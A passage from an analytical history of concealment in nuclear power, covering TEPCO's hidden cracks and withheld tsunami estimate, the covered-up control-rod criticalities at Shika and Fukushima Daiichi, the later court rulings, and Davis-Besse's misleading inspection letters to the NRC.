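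Opponents objected that the industry had broken a rule and was now getting it relaxed. *Nuke Info Tokyo* warned that the new standard would reduce safety margins in ageing plants to cut costs, and Fukushima's prefectural assembly voted against it in October 2002. Kobayashi replied that the change was not a concession to TEPCO. Specialists had begun drafting the standard around 1993, the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers had published it in 2000, and a government committee had endorsed it in July 2002, a month before the scandal broke.

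Kobayashi is right about the dates, and the reform made sense. An engineer who finds a small crack now has a lawful way to keep the reactor running and so has much less reason to hide it, though the motive to hide a large crack remains. The calculation is also only as accurate as the measurement of the crack, which the operator or its contractor makes.

### Was safety ever affected?

TEPCO maintained that none of the 29 cases had compromised safety. NISA agreed that the cracks posed no immediate risk, as did the Nuclear Safety Commission after its own analysis. GE had told TEPCO much the same about the 26 cases it added. Nobody was hurt, and regulators in other countries have allowed reactors with cracked shrouds to operate. TEPCO was probably right about most of the individual cracks.

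If the reported leak rate of 2 percent a day is right, unit 1's containment could have let out far more radioactive material in an accident than its limit allowed. Staff did not repair the leaking valve until the next periodic inspection, so the reactor apparently ran for a whole cycle with a containment that could not have passed an honestly conducted leak test. The Nuclear Safety Commission found the leak rate within the limit when it monitored a new test in 2002, but that result doesn't show what the rate was in 1992.

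The assurance that the cracks were safe also came late. TEPCO gave NISA its final safety analysis on 28 August 2002, and NISA announced the next day that the cases had no serious effect on safety. *Nuke Info Tokyo* pointed out that NISA's verdict relied on TEPCO's calculations. Staff deciding what to hide in the 1990s had less evidence to support their confidence. TEPCO conceded that it had never reviewed in detail the cracks in the shrouds it replaced at four reactors, so it passed up the best evidence of how deep they had gone. The analysis also could not cover cracks that nobody had found. GE had failed to carry out 34 checks it was supposed to do for TEPCO at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit 2, and a later investigation found a crack there that TEPCO had not known about, running almost all the way round part of the shroud.

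Judging each flaw separately can also mislead. A cracked shroud matters most if a recirculation pipe breaks, and TEPCO was hiding cracks in recirculation pipes too. Seven reactors appear on both lists, though not necessarily for the same years. MITI officials did not know enough to ask whether any reactor had both kinds of crack at the same time.

TEPCO's concealment also kept information from other operators. By the 1990s the industry was turning to a steel called 316L, which it thought less prone to cracking than the older type. The shroud at Fukushima Daini unit 3 was made of 316L. TEPCO knew of signs of cracks in the shroud in 1994 and of cracks almost all the way round it in 1997, but reported nothing until July 2001. GE, whose inspections had found the signs, could have warned its other customers, but operators who relied on TEPCO's public reports would have gone on believing for seven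 years that the new steel was resisting cracks.

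## What Japanese operators still hid after the 2002 scandal

The reforms of 2003 gave Japanese engineers less reason to hide small cracks, but they did not uncover what operators had already hidden. In 2007 a second search of old records revealed two accidental chain reactions, one more than 28 years old. Four years later, the Fukushima Daiichi disaster led to the disclosure of a tsunami estimate that TEPCO had kept from the regulator for almost three years.

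### The second search of the records

After power companies admitted in 2006 that they had mishandled data on hydroelectric plants, the regulator, NISA, ordered all twelve companies on 30 November to look for falsified data at every power station they owned. According to the minutes of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, NISA officials told it in April 2007 that they wanted to end a cycle in which staff kept altering new records to match old falsifications. They also wanted operators to share what they had learned from accidents.

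NISA assessed 316 cases and put 50 in its most serious category, for breaches of the law that had harmed safety or might have. Eleven of the 50 concerned nuclear plants. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Nuclear State and Industry* gives totals of 10,646 irregularities, 455 of them at nuclear plants. These totals are higher because a single case in NISA's count could cover many similar acts.

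Some of the nuclear cases resembled those of 2002. In 1992, TEPCO staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit 1 made a broken cooling pump appear to be running so that the reactor would pass an inspection. In 1988, a control rod drive mechanism broke at Fukushima Daini unit 4, and TEPCO replaced it without the legally required inspection. TEPCO then had Hitachi make another mechanism with the serial number needed to hide the replacement, according to Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO disguised N-plant parts to evade state inspection* (2007). The weekly has links to the Japanese Communist Party, but NISA gave much the same account.

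TEPCO had also left three scrams out of its records, in 1984, 1985 and 1992, although scrams are usually hard to hide. These three happened while staff were starting up a reactor or taking it out of service for inspection, which probably made them easier to conceal.

In 2004 the government reported that the other operators had failed to report cracks but had not falsified any records. The new search showed that two of them, Hokuriku Electric and the Japan Atomic Power Company, had falsified records of other kinds. Japan Atomic Power had adjusted an instrument at its Tokai Daini plant so that the airflow in a safety system seemed to meet the required rate. In 1997 it had also closed off a leaking valve at Tsuruga unit 2 before a containment leak test without telling the inspector, much as TEPCO had done at Fukushima Daiichi five years earlier.

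After the 2002 scandal, TEPCO spent five months and 14,800 person-days of work comparing about 7.96 million pages of documents, according to its 2007 report on a second search. The first search looked for records that contradicted one another, so it could miss falsified records that had been made to agree. TEPCO also admitted that in 2002 its staff had not felt able to volunteer what they knew. For the second search, it relied much more on questioning people. Its interviews, questionnaires and group discussions on nuclear plants drew 7,246 responses from employees, retired staff, contractors and manufacturers.

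### How a control rod can slip out

Both hidden chain reactions started the same way. A boiling water reactor's control rods enter the core from below, so gravity pulls them out. Water pressure moves each rod, and a latch that catches in notches about 15 centimetres apart holds it in place. To withdraw a rod, the system lifts it slightly to free the latch, holds the latch open and pushes the rod down.

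During maintenance, staff isolate each rod by closing two valves, one on the water line that pushes the rod in and one on the line that pushes it out. If they do this to many rods without first stopping the flow of water, pressure builds up in the lines that are still open. The pressure can lift a rod and free its latch. If staff then close that rod's insertion valve before its withdrawal valve, pressure in the withdrawal line drives the rod out of the core.

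### Fifteen minutes at Shika

On 18 June 1999, Hokuriku Electric's Shika unit 1 was shut down for inspection. White notes in *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up* that the lids were off both the reactor vessel and the containment. Staff were preparing to test the emergency insertion of a single rod and had to isolate the other 88. The written procedure required them to cut the water flow to zero first, but they began closing valves before anyone had done so. A high-pressure alarm had been switched off because of earlier work.

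At 2:18 a.m. three rods slid 60 to 150 centimetres out of the core and the reactor went critical. The protection system sent a scram signal, but the rods could not go back in because the valves on their insertion lines were closed and the tanks that force rods in during a scram held no pressure. The chain reaction went on for 15 minutes, until staff reopened the valves and the rods went back in.

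Nobody knows how much power the reactor produced, because the neutron monitors went off their scale and about eight minutes of data are missing. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* describes two possibilities that Hokuriku calculated. In the milder one, power rose to 2 percent of its normal maximum within six seconds. In the other, reactivity exceeded the share of delayed neutrons, and power jumped to 15 percent before the hot fuel slowed the reaction. NISA accepted Hokuriku's conclusion that the fuel had survived in either case and that nobody had received a harmful dose. It provisionally rated the accident at level 2 on the international scale.

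The head of the operations section alerted the plant manager and others, and 14 people met in the emergency response room that night. According to Hokuriku's report of March 2007, many of them understood that something serious had happened. Some said it might have been a criticality, while others suggested electrical noise. The company was due to start building a second reactor at Shika about two months later, and those present knew that reporting the event could delay construction. The manager decided to tell nobody outside the company. The plant's chief reactor engineer, whose legal duty was to supervise safety, was also a deputy to the manager and did not object.

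In a video conference, staff at the plant then told Hokuriku's head office and two branch offices that there had been a false signal. The head of the operations section told the shift to leave the accident out of its log. Somebody wrote "inspection" on the chart where the neutron readings ran off the scale, and the page of the alarm printout that covered the accident disappeared from the files. Three outside lawyers later found no evidence that head office had known the truth. If they were right, staff at the plant deceived their own company as well as the government.

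Three months after the accident at Shika, the fatal criticality accident at Tokaimura made such accidents a national concern, but Hokuriku's staff still said nothing. An employee finally disclosed the Shika accident in 2007 in reply to a company questionnaire, according to a seminar paper that Keiji Kobayashi, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, gave at Kyoto University that May. Another employee had privately kept a copy of part of the missing printout, which let investigators reconstruct the sequence of events. Hokuriku announced the accident on 15 March, and NISA ordered the reactor to shut down the same day.

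### Seven and a half hours at Fukushima Daiichi

A week later, TEPCO disclosed a longer accident. On 2 November 1978, staff were preparing Fukushima Daiichi unit 3 for a pressure test when five of its 137 control rods slipped. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) recounts the events from TEPCO's report. At about 3 a.m. the night shift noticed an unusually high neutron reading, but did not suspect the rods and took no action. A member of the next shift checked the rod positions at about 8 a.m. and realised what had happened. Staff had the rods back in place at around 10:30, then rewrote the plant's log to hide the accident.

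The evidence is thinner than at Shika. Investigators had the memories of staff on duty and a memo in which an engineer at Toshiba, the reactor's manufacturer, noted that rods had slipped and neutrons had increased. Akio Komori, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, called the possibility of criticality "extremely high", according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents*. Keiji Kobayashi complained that TEPCO would not release the calculations behind its conclusion, so outsiders could not check it. But TEPCO had little reason to invent such an accident, and NISA put it among the eleven gravest nuclear cases.

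### The slips that nobody shared

After Hokuriku's announcement, NISA asked every operator of boiling water reactors to look for similar events. The search brought the total to ten.

| Year | Reactor | Operator | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Fukushima Daiichi 3 | TEPCO | Five rods slipped and the reactor probably went critical for up to seven and a half hours |
| 1979 | Fukushima Daiichi 5 | TEPCO | Slip without criticality |
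| 1980 | Fukushima Daiichi 2 | TEPCO | Slip without criticality |
| 1988 | Onagawa 1 | Tohoku Electric | Rods slipped, but too far apart to start a chain reaction |
| 1991 | Hamaoka 3 | Chubu Electric | Three rods slipped, one of them all the way out |
| 1993 | Fukushima Daini 3 | TEPCO | Slip without criticality, after which TEPCO changed its procedure |
| 1996 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | TEPCO | Four rods moved during a test because their power was on |
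| 1998 | Fukushima Daiichi 4 | TEPCO | 34 rods slipped by about 15 centimetres each |
| 1999 | Shika 1 | Hokuriku Electric | Three rods slipped and the reactor went critical for 15 minutes |
| 2000 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 | TEPCO | Two rods slipped, without criticality |

NISA traced two of the slips to how staff had handled power supplies and the other eight to problems like those at Shika. At least six slips like Shika's had therefore happened at other plants before June 1999. TEPCO revised its procedure after the 1993 slip but told no other plants about either, according to Japan Press Weekly's *At 4 other N-plants, control rods fell off* (2007).

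Most of this silence broke no law. The operators said they had no duty to report a slip that did not start a chain reaction, and NISA did not dispute this. The 1978 accident was different because TEPCO's staff falsified a record to hide it. It was also the most useful warning, since it showed that a slip could make a shut-down reactor go critical.

According to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission and the industry ministry both said that sharing experience could have prevented the accident at Shika. In *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007), the commission went further and described such a cover-up as a refusal to take part in the system by which the world's nuclear operators learn from one another's mistakes.

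A good objection to the officials' claim is that a bulletin from TEPCO might not have reached the people at the valves if knowledge inside the plant did not. Shika's written procedure already gave the right order of steps, but staff did not follow it. The plant's operations section knew that closing the valves could raise the pressure, but nobody had asked it to approve the procedure.

Even so, the officials were probably right. News that five rods had slipped and a reactor had gone critical would have been a stronger warning than a line in a procedure. It could have led operators to lock the valves and keep the pressure alarm on, both of which Hokuriku listed among its remedies in March 2007. The slip at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in April 2000 offers some support for this. By TEPCO's account, staff there tried to give the water a way out before they isolated the rods, but the valve they used had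 barely opened. When an alarm showed that rods were drifting, they stopped work at once, and the reactor stayed subcritical.

That slip came ten months after Shika. Hokuriku's staff had worked out that pressure caused their accident and corrected their procedure within three days, but they could not warn TEPCO without revealing what they were hiding. Each company's concealment thus harmed the other, since TEPCO's earlier silence had left Hokuriku without a warning. TEPCO had also failed to learn from its own experience, since seven of the ten slips happened at its plants.

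### Had the reforms worked?

NISA thought that operators had improved since the scandal. None of the nuclear falsifications that broke the law dated from after October 2003, when the new inspection system began. Under that system, NISA's inspectors checked how operators did their work as well as the results, and operators had to keep formal records of anything that failed to meet requirements.

That evidence is encouraging but weak, because it came from the operators' own searches. Shika's staff had kept their secret for almost eight years and TEPCO's had kept theirs for 28, so less than four years without a known case proves little. NISA conceded to campaigners in April 2007 that it could not be sure it had found everything. Hamaoka's operator later chose favourable earthquake data, which shows that misconduct did not stop in 2003.

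The commission's chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, said that several of NISA's 30 new measures repeated what the 2003 reforms were already supposed to have achieved. He asked why the same things were needed again if the reforms had worked, and why the report did not explain what had gone wrong if they had not. He also saw no sign in the report that NISA was learning. NISA's director-general admitted that this was still a weakness.

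NISA ordered changes to the safety rules for nine reactors and gave them special inspections, which it expected to lengthen their next outages by a week or two. It did not suspend any licences. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center called this lenient and contrasted it with the year-long suspension of Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 after the 2002 scandal. Kondo replied in effect that a suspension is meant to make a plant safe, not to punish its owner for the past. His argument is sound, but it left Japan without a suitable penalty for an old concealment. In the same year, an IAEA review mission commended Japan for strengthening its nuclear laws in response to past incidents.

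### The 15.7-metre wave

TEPCO's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, chaired the committee that oversaw the company's 2007 search. Masataka Shimizu, a vice president, and Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division, also had leading roles on the committee. Within about a year, the nuclear division had a new and unwelcome finding.

The ground around units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi was 10 metres above sea level, and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling were at 4 metres. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. It raised the design height to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and later to 6.1 metres.

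In July 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate how such an earthquake would affect its plants. A TEPCO employee wrote in an e-mail that the company had resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA dropped the request. The e-mail came to light years later in a lawsuit.

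The question of tsunami risk came up again in 2006, when new guidelines required operators to check old plants against current knowledge of earthquakes. TEPCO's civil engineers expected to have to take the government's earthquake assessment into account, and they commissioned a calculation from a TEPCO subsidiary. In March 2008 the subsidiary calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the Fukushima Daiichi site.

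In June the engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how operators should treat the government's assessment. The study would take years, and TEPCO would use the existing method in the meantime. That September, a document for a meeting at the plant described tsunami countermeasures as unavoidable. The organisers collected the copies afterwards and kept the subject out of the minutes because the information was sensitive.

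In 2009 NISA asked TEPCO about another threat, a repeat of the Jogan tsunami, which had flooded the coast further north in 869. TEPCO reported selectively, giving NISA estimates of between 8 and 9 metres without mentioning the 15.7-metre figure. NISA was also at fault, because even an 8-metre wave would have swamped the seawater pumps and it did not insist on protection for them. TEPCO did not show NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

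Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres above sea level around units 1 to 4 of the plant. The water flooded the emergency generators and switchgear, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO described the tsunami as beyond anything it could have expected. The public learned of the 2008 calculation only in August 2011.

### The case for waiting

Muto's decision was less reckless than it looks now. No historical record showed a great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The government's assessment took a danger known mainly from further north and extended it to that coast, and the government body rated its confidence in parts of the assessment as low. Another government council, responsible for disaster planning, had left the Fukushima scenario out of its work. Asking a professional society for advice before spending tens of billions of yen was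 normal in the industry.

The 2011 earthquake also released about 16 times as much energy as the one in the 2008 model, and its tsunami came from a different direction. The model had predicted the highest water at the southern end of the site, so a wall designed from it might not have kept the sea out in front of the reactors.

These points are a better defence of delaying the wall than of doing almost nothing in the meantime. Watertight doors, or spare batteries and generators on higher ground, would have cost much less. The Japan Atomic Power Company raised the walls around the seawater pumps at Tokai Daini after the local prefecture made a new tsunami estimate. The work was not quite finished in March 2011, but it kept enough pumps running to cool the reactor. The society that TEPCO consulted was not fully independent, since many members of its tsunami committee worked for the utilities.

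Uncertainty about the estimate does not explain TEPCO's silence either. TEPCO could have given NISA the figure and explained its doubts. Its engineers took the figure seriously enough to bring it to their senior managers, and NISA was supposed to be judging whether the plant could withstand a tsunami.

### A captured regulator

Japan's parliament set up its own commission on the Fukushima disaster. The commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed 1,167 people. In its July 2012 report, it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning that they had come to serve the companies they oversaw instead of the public.

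The commission found that since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA did not make TEPCO act. The commission also described how, in the early 1990s, safety officials decided that operators need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the operators to write the justification. Operators knew more than officials about their plants, and they used the industry's federation to oppose or delay new rules. They feared that stricter rules would interrupt operation and help opponents who were suing to close reactors.

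For most of three years NISA did not know about TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, but it knew about the general danger and did not press for answers. Because the industry had captured its regulator, more honesty from TEPCO would not necessarily have made NISA tougher. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the industry ministry.

In June 2012, TEPCO still maintained in its internal investigation that it could not have foreseen the tsunami. But in October, a reform task force reporting to outside advisers wrote that TEPCO could have prepared better and had held back partly because managers feared the consequences of adding new measures against severe accidents. They worried that the measures would suggest the existing plants were unsafe, alarm people nearby, and strengthen lawsuits and the anti-nuclear movement. They also feared having to shut reactors down until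 the work was done.

This resembles the motive behind the hidden cracks. The industry had told the public that its plants were already safe, so any improvement seemed to admit that they were not. The task force had some reason to be contrite, because it was writing when TEPCO needed to win back public trust. But the task force's admission also exposed former managers to blame in court, so it deserves more weight than the earlier denials.

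### What the courts decided

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the disaster. A panel of citizens overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers put Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto on trial in June 2017 for professional negligence. The case concerned the deaths of 44 people, mainly patients evacuated from a local hospital, and injuries to 13 others in explosions at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting the plant down would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the government's assessment was not reliable enough to require this.

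Shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022, a different panel of judges at the same court took the opposite view of the same assessment and ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, or about 97 billion dollars at the time. The presiding judge said TEPCO's measures "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility", Fortune (2022) reported. Nuclear Engineering International called the award probably the largest in Japanese history. The court cleared a fifth defendant, Akio Komori, who had announced the results of the inquiry into the 1978 accident.

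Courts have since ruled for the executives in both the criminal case and the shareholders' suit. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, a ruling at odds with the shareholders' victory, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* noted. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, holding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday. Katsumata had died the year before. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award on similar grounds, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The shareholders said they would appeal.

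In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was also not liable to evacuees who had sued it for failing to make TEPCO act. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed from the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami. One of the four judges dissented.

These rulings strongly support the executives' claim that the 2008 estimate did not oblige them to close the plant. They do much less to settle whether TEPCO should have given NISA the figure that year. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The uncertainty that helped to acquit the executives does not resolve the question of disclosure.

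### The word "meltdown"

During the disaster, TEPCO described three melted reactors as having "core damage" and did not officially acknowledge the meltdowns until May. On 12 March a NISA spokesman told reporters that a meltdown was possible, and NISA soon took him off the briefings. On 14 March, while Muto was speaking at a press conference, TEPCO's president, Shimizu, had a public relations official pass him an instruction not to use the term "core meltdown".

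The company later told investigators from Niigata prefecture, where it wanted to restart the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, that it had had no clear definition of a meltdown. In February 2016 it admitted that its own emergency manual defined a meltdown as core damage exceeding 5 percent. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff who followed the manual could have declared a meltdown within three days of the accident.

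TEPCO then hired three lawyers to investigate. In their 70-page report of June 2016, they concluded that the company had used the milder term despite knowing that the damage was far worse than it implied, according to the South China Morning Post. They thought it highly likely that the government had put pressure on Shimizu. The Japan Times (2016) reported that somebody in the government had been unhappy that TEPCO released a photograph of the wrecked unit 1 building without warning.

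The lawyers had no direct evidence of such pressure and had not interviewed the politicians concerned. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, denied that he or Prime Minister Naoto Kan had given any such order. He also found the report's timing suspicious because it came a month before an election, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company not to use the word*. In 2018, a joint inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata prefecture reported that Shimizu had acted on his own judgment, without an order from the prime minister's office.

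TEPCO's president in 2016, Naomi Hirose, admitted that the company had concealed the meltdowns. TEPCO (2016) also apologised for its former leaders' lack of transparency. However, Dale Klein, a former chairman of the American NRC who headed a panel advising TEPCO on safety, told reporters that the staff had been concentrating on making the reactors safe rather than on their choice of words, and that American regulators did not usually say "meltdown" either, according to The Japan Times (2016).

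Klein's point partly holds for the engineers, but the instruction came from the president's office and concerned only what the public would be told. It probably had little practical effect. The government had ordered people within 20 km to leave on 12 March, and within days TEPCO published estimates that 70 percent of the fuel rods in unit 1 and 33 percent of those in unit 2 were damaged. A specialist could infer a meltdown from those figures, but most residents could not. It took five years and persistent questions from Niigata to establish that TEPCO had chosen its words to keep residents from knowing about the meltdown.

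## Concealment under stronger oversight: Davis-Besse and Kori

Plant staff also deceived regulators that were more independent than the Soviet and Japanese ones, which were too close to the organisations they supervised. In 2001, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misled the American NRC about how well they had inspected a badly corroded reactor. In 2012, managers at South Korea's Kori plant hid a complete loss of power from a regulator that the country had made independent only months before.

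### How acid ate into the reactor's lid

Davis-Besse has a pressurised water reactor, whose cooling water reaches about 315°C and more than 130 times atmospheric pressure. Staff add boric acid to the water to fine-tune the chain reaction, because boron absorbs neutrons. The lid of the reactor vessel, known as the head, is a dome of carbon steel about 17 centimetres thick. The control rods pass through it in 69 tubes called nozzles. Boric acid corrodes carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the dome, but the outside is unlined.

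In the 1990s, nozzles in reactors of this kind began to crack. Water that leaks through a crack turns to steam and leaves its boric acid on the head. Near the top of Davis-Besse's head, acid from a leak at nozzle 3 dissolved the steel down to the lining. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches (about 130 to 190 square centimetres), according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary by the US Energy Department. The lining there was about 9.5 millimetres thick and was holding the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do, as NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) explains. If it had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the emergency systems would have had to keep the core cool.

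Staff had seen signs of trouble for years. During refuelling shutdowns they inspected the head by pushing a camera through 18 small openings around its base, but they could never see the very top. In 1996 an engineer, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 percent of the head and suggested fitting access doors, according to an appeals court opinion that NRC staff attached to a legal filing (NRC 2010). The company never fitted the doors. By 2000 the deposits blocked five of the openings, and the cleaning crew had to break off chunks with bars. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the cleaning, put a hold on the head that required action before the plant restarted. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the hold, stating that the crew would remove all the deposits before the restart, but the crew did not remove them all.

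Boric acid was also collecting elsewhere in the building. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. Staff thought the deposits were reddish-brown because the coolers themselves were rusting.

The staff also had a familiar explanation for the deposits on the head. Joints above it had leaked before, and staff attributed the deposits to those joints in each inspection report. The company later acknowledged that staff had recognised all the problems but seen "no collective significance" in them. Neither criminal trial produced evidence that anyone knew about the cavity before March 2002. The staff did not know about it, though they had passed up several chances to look for it. They did conceal from the NRC how little of the head they had been able to see.

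### The letters of autumn 2001

In 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. Such a crack can sever a nozzle, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the reactor head. Operators shared this news quickly. Geisen represented Davis-Besse in a group of owners whose reactors came from the same designer, and by the spring he was giving presentations on the cracks.

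On 3 August 2001 the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which listed Davis-Besse among the plants most likely to have such cracks. The NRC wanted these plants to inspect every nozzle by 31 December or justify running longer. They also had to describe their inspections of the past four years and anything that had obstructed the view.

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. Steven Moffitt, its director of technical services, testified that shutting down early would disrupt the plant's use of fuel for decades. He also mentioned cost, the effect of a Christmas shutdown on morale, and workers' exposure to radiation.

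Between 4 September and 1 November the company sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. The argument depended on the 1996 inspection. The company reasoned that if no nozzle was leaking then, any leak had begun in May 1996 at the earliest, and a crack would need seven and a half years to grow to a dangerous size. One letter therefore claimed that staff had inspected "the entire" head in 1996. Melvin Holmberg, an expert witness for the prosecution, later reviewed the tapes and counted the nozzles.

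| Inspection | Nozzles the company reported viewing (of 69) | Nozzles visible on the tapes | Nozzles visible well enough for the NRC's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company also reported selectively. On 30 October it sent photographs labelled "representative" that left out the larger piles of boric acid. Nine days later Geisen showed NRC staff excerpts from the tapes. Allen Hiser of the NRC testified that Geisen jumped between scenes and declined to play the 2000 tape because it was "even worse", but said he had no idea whether Geisen meant to skip the bad parts. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape.

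Goyal had objected from the start, questioning drafts that claimed staff had inspected 95 percent, and then 90 percent, of the nozzles in 2000. He refused to sign off on the first letter until Siemaszko assured him in person that the whole head was visible on the tapes. According to Gibbons (2010), in *United States v. Siemaszko*, Goyal asked Siemaszko a year later about the claims of a complete inspection. Siemaszko answered that "Licensing wanted 100 percent", meaning the department that dealt with the NRC.

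### Why the NRC agreed to wait

NRC staff were hard to convince. In September they urged the company to shut the plant down before the end of the year, and in November they drafted an order that would have forced it to do so. On 28 November the company offered to shut down on 16 February 2002, earlier than it had planned, and to examine every nozzle. The NRC accepted in early December.

The inspection found cracks right through the walls of three nozzles. On 6 March, while staff were repairing nozzle 3, the equipment behaved oddly, so they removed it. The nozzle tipped against its neighbour because the steel that should have held it upright was gone. Two days later, after clearing away the boric acid, they saw the cavity. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

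In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, criticised the agency for letting Davis-Besse run past the deadline. He concluded that it had done so largely to spare the company money, and that it seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. He also found that NRC staff had not fully understood the company's interim precautions when they accepted them, and had not documented their reasoning.

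The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the commissioners unanimously rejected all of this except part of the last point. He wrote that the NRC's experts had agreed that running until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be the size and type they had predicted. The experts had not known about the corrosion, he argued, so blaming them for it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

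Meserve was right that the NRC had not knowingly accepted a hole in the reactor. But its staff had relied partly on the company's account of its inspections, which they could have checked by asking for the complete tapes and counting the nozzles. When Hiser reviewed the tapes in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than the company had led him to expect.

The NRC had missed earlier evidence too. During the 2000 shutdown, its resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the head, which GAO later reproduced. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reported that by January 2004 a senior NRC official had acknowledged that the agency's work during that shutdown amounted to an "institutional failure". *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) noted that on one day in April 2002, the NRC both reported how gravely the corrosion had reduced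 safety and rated Davis-Besse among the country's best plants.

INPO was also evaluating plants throughout these years, but its peer reviews did not get the head cleaned. Because its evaluations are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers overlooked the deposits or noticed them and failed to persuade the company to act. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up what they knew about leaks and corrosion. In 1993, the industry had judged that staff would notice a leaking nozzle before it could do much damage, and the NRC had agreed.

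### Fines and trials

In April 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to NRC (2006). In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the government holds back charges as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The $28 million included more than $23 million in fines and $4.3 million for community projects, and the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained from the delay, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors said the company could not pass either fine on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

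The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reported that Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, called the penalty "a slap on the wrist" and complained that prosecutors had indicted only mid-level staff. FirstEnergy, the parent company, had an annual income of $878 million. His complaint about the indictments is harder to assess, because prosecutors had to prove what each person knew, and much of their evidence concerned the people who had written and checked the letters.

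A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the replies to the NRC. Goyal and three other employees accepted deferred prosecution. Geisen refused the same offer and went on trial with Cook in October 2007. He accepted that the statements were false but said he had not known this at the time and had not meant to deceive anyone. But an NRC investigator testified that Geisen had admitted watching the tapes in August 2001, before the first letter.

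The judge told the jury that it could convict Geisen if he had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false and had deliberately closed his eyes to it, but not if he had merely been careless or foolish. This instruction is one way to classify managers who suspect a problem and avoid looking. The jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three counts, in what the judge called "a close case". Geisen received three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2010, though one of its three judges wanted a new trial because the jury had heard about the prosecution's dealings with four of its witnesses but not that Geisen had turned down a deal.

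The NRC had separately banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years. In *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen* (2009), he argued that being aware of particular facts did not prove that he intended to deceive. The NRC's licensing board set the ban aside because the agency's staff had not shown that he probably knew the information was false, and the commissioners upheld that decision (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)*, 2011). A jury applying a much stricter standard of proof had already convicted him. The jury may have relied on deliberate ignorance instead of actual knowledge, which would reconcile the two results.

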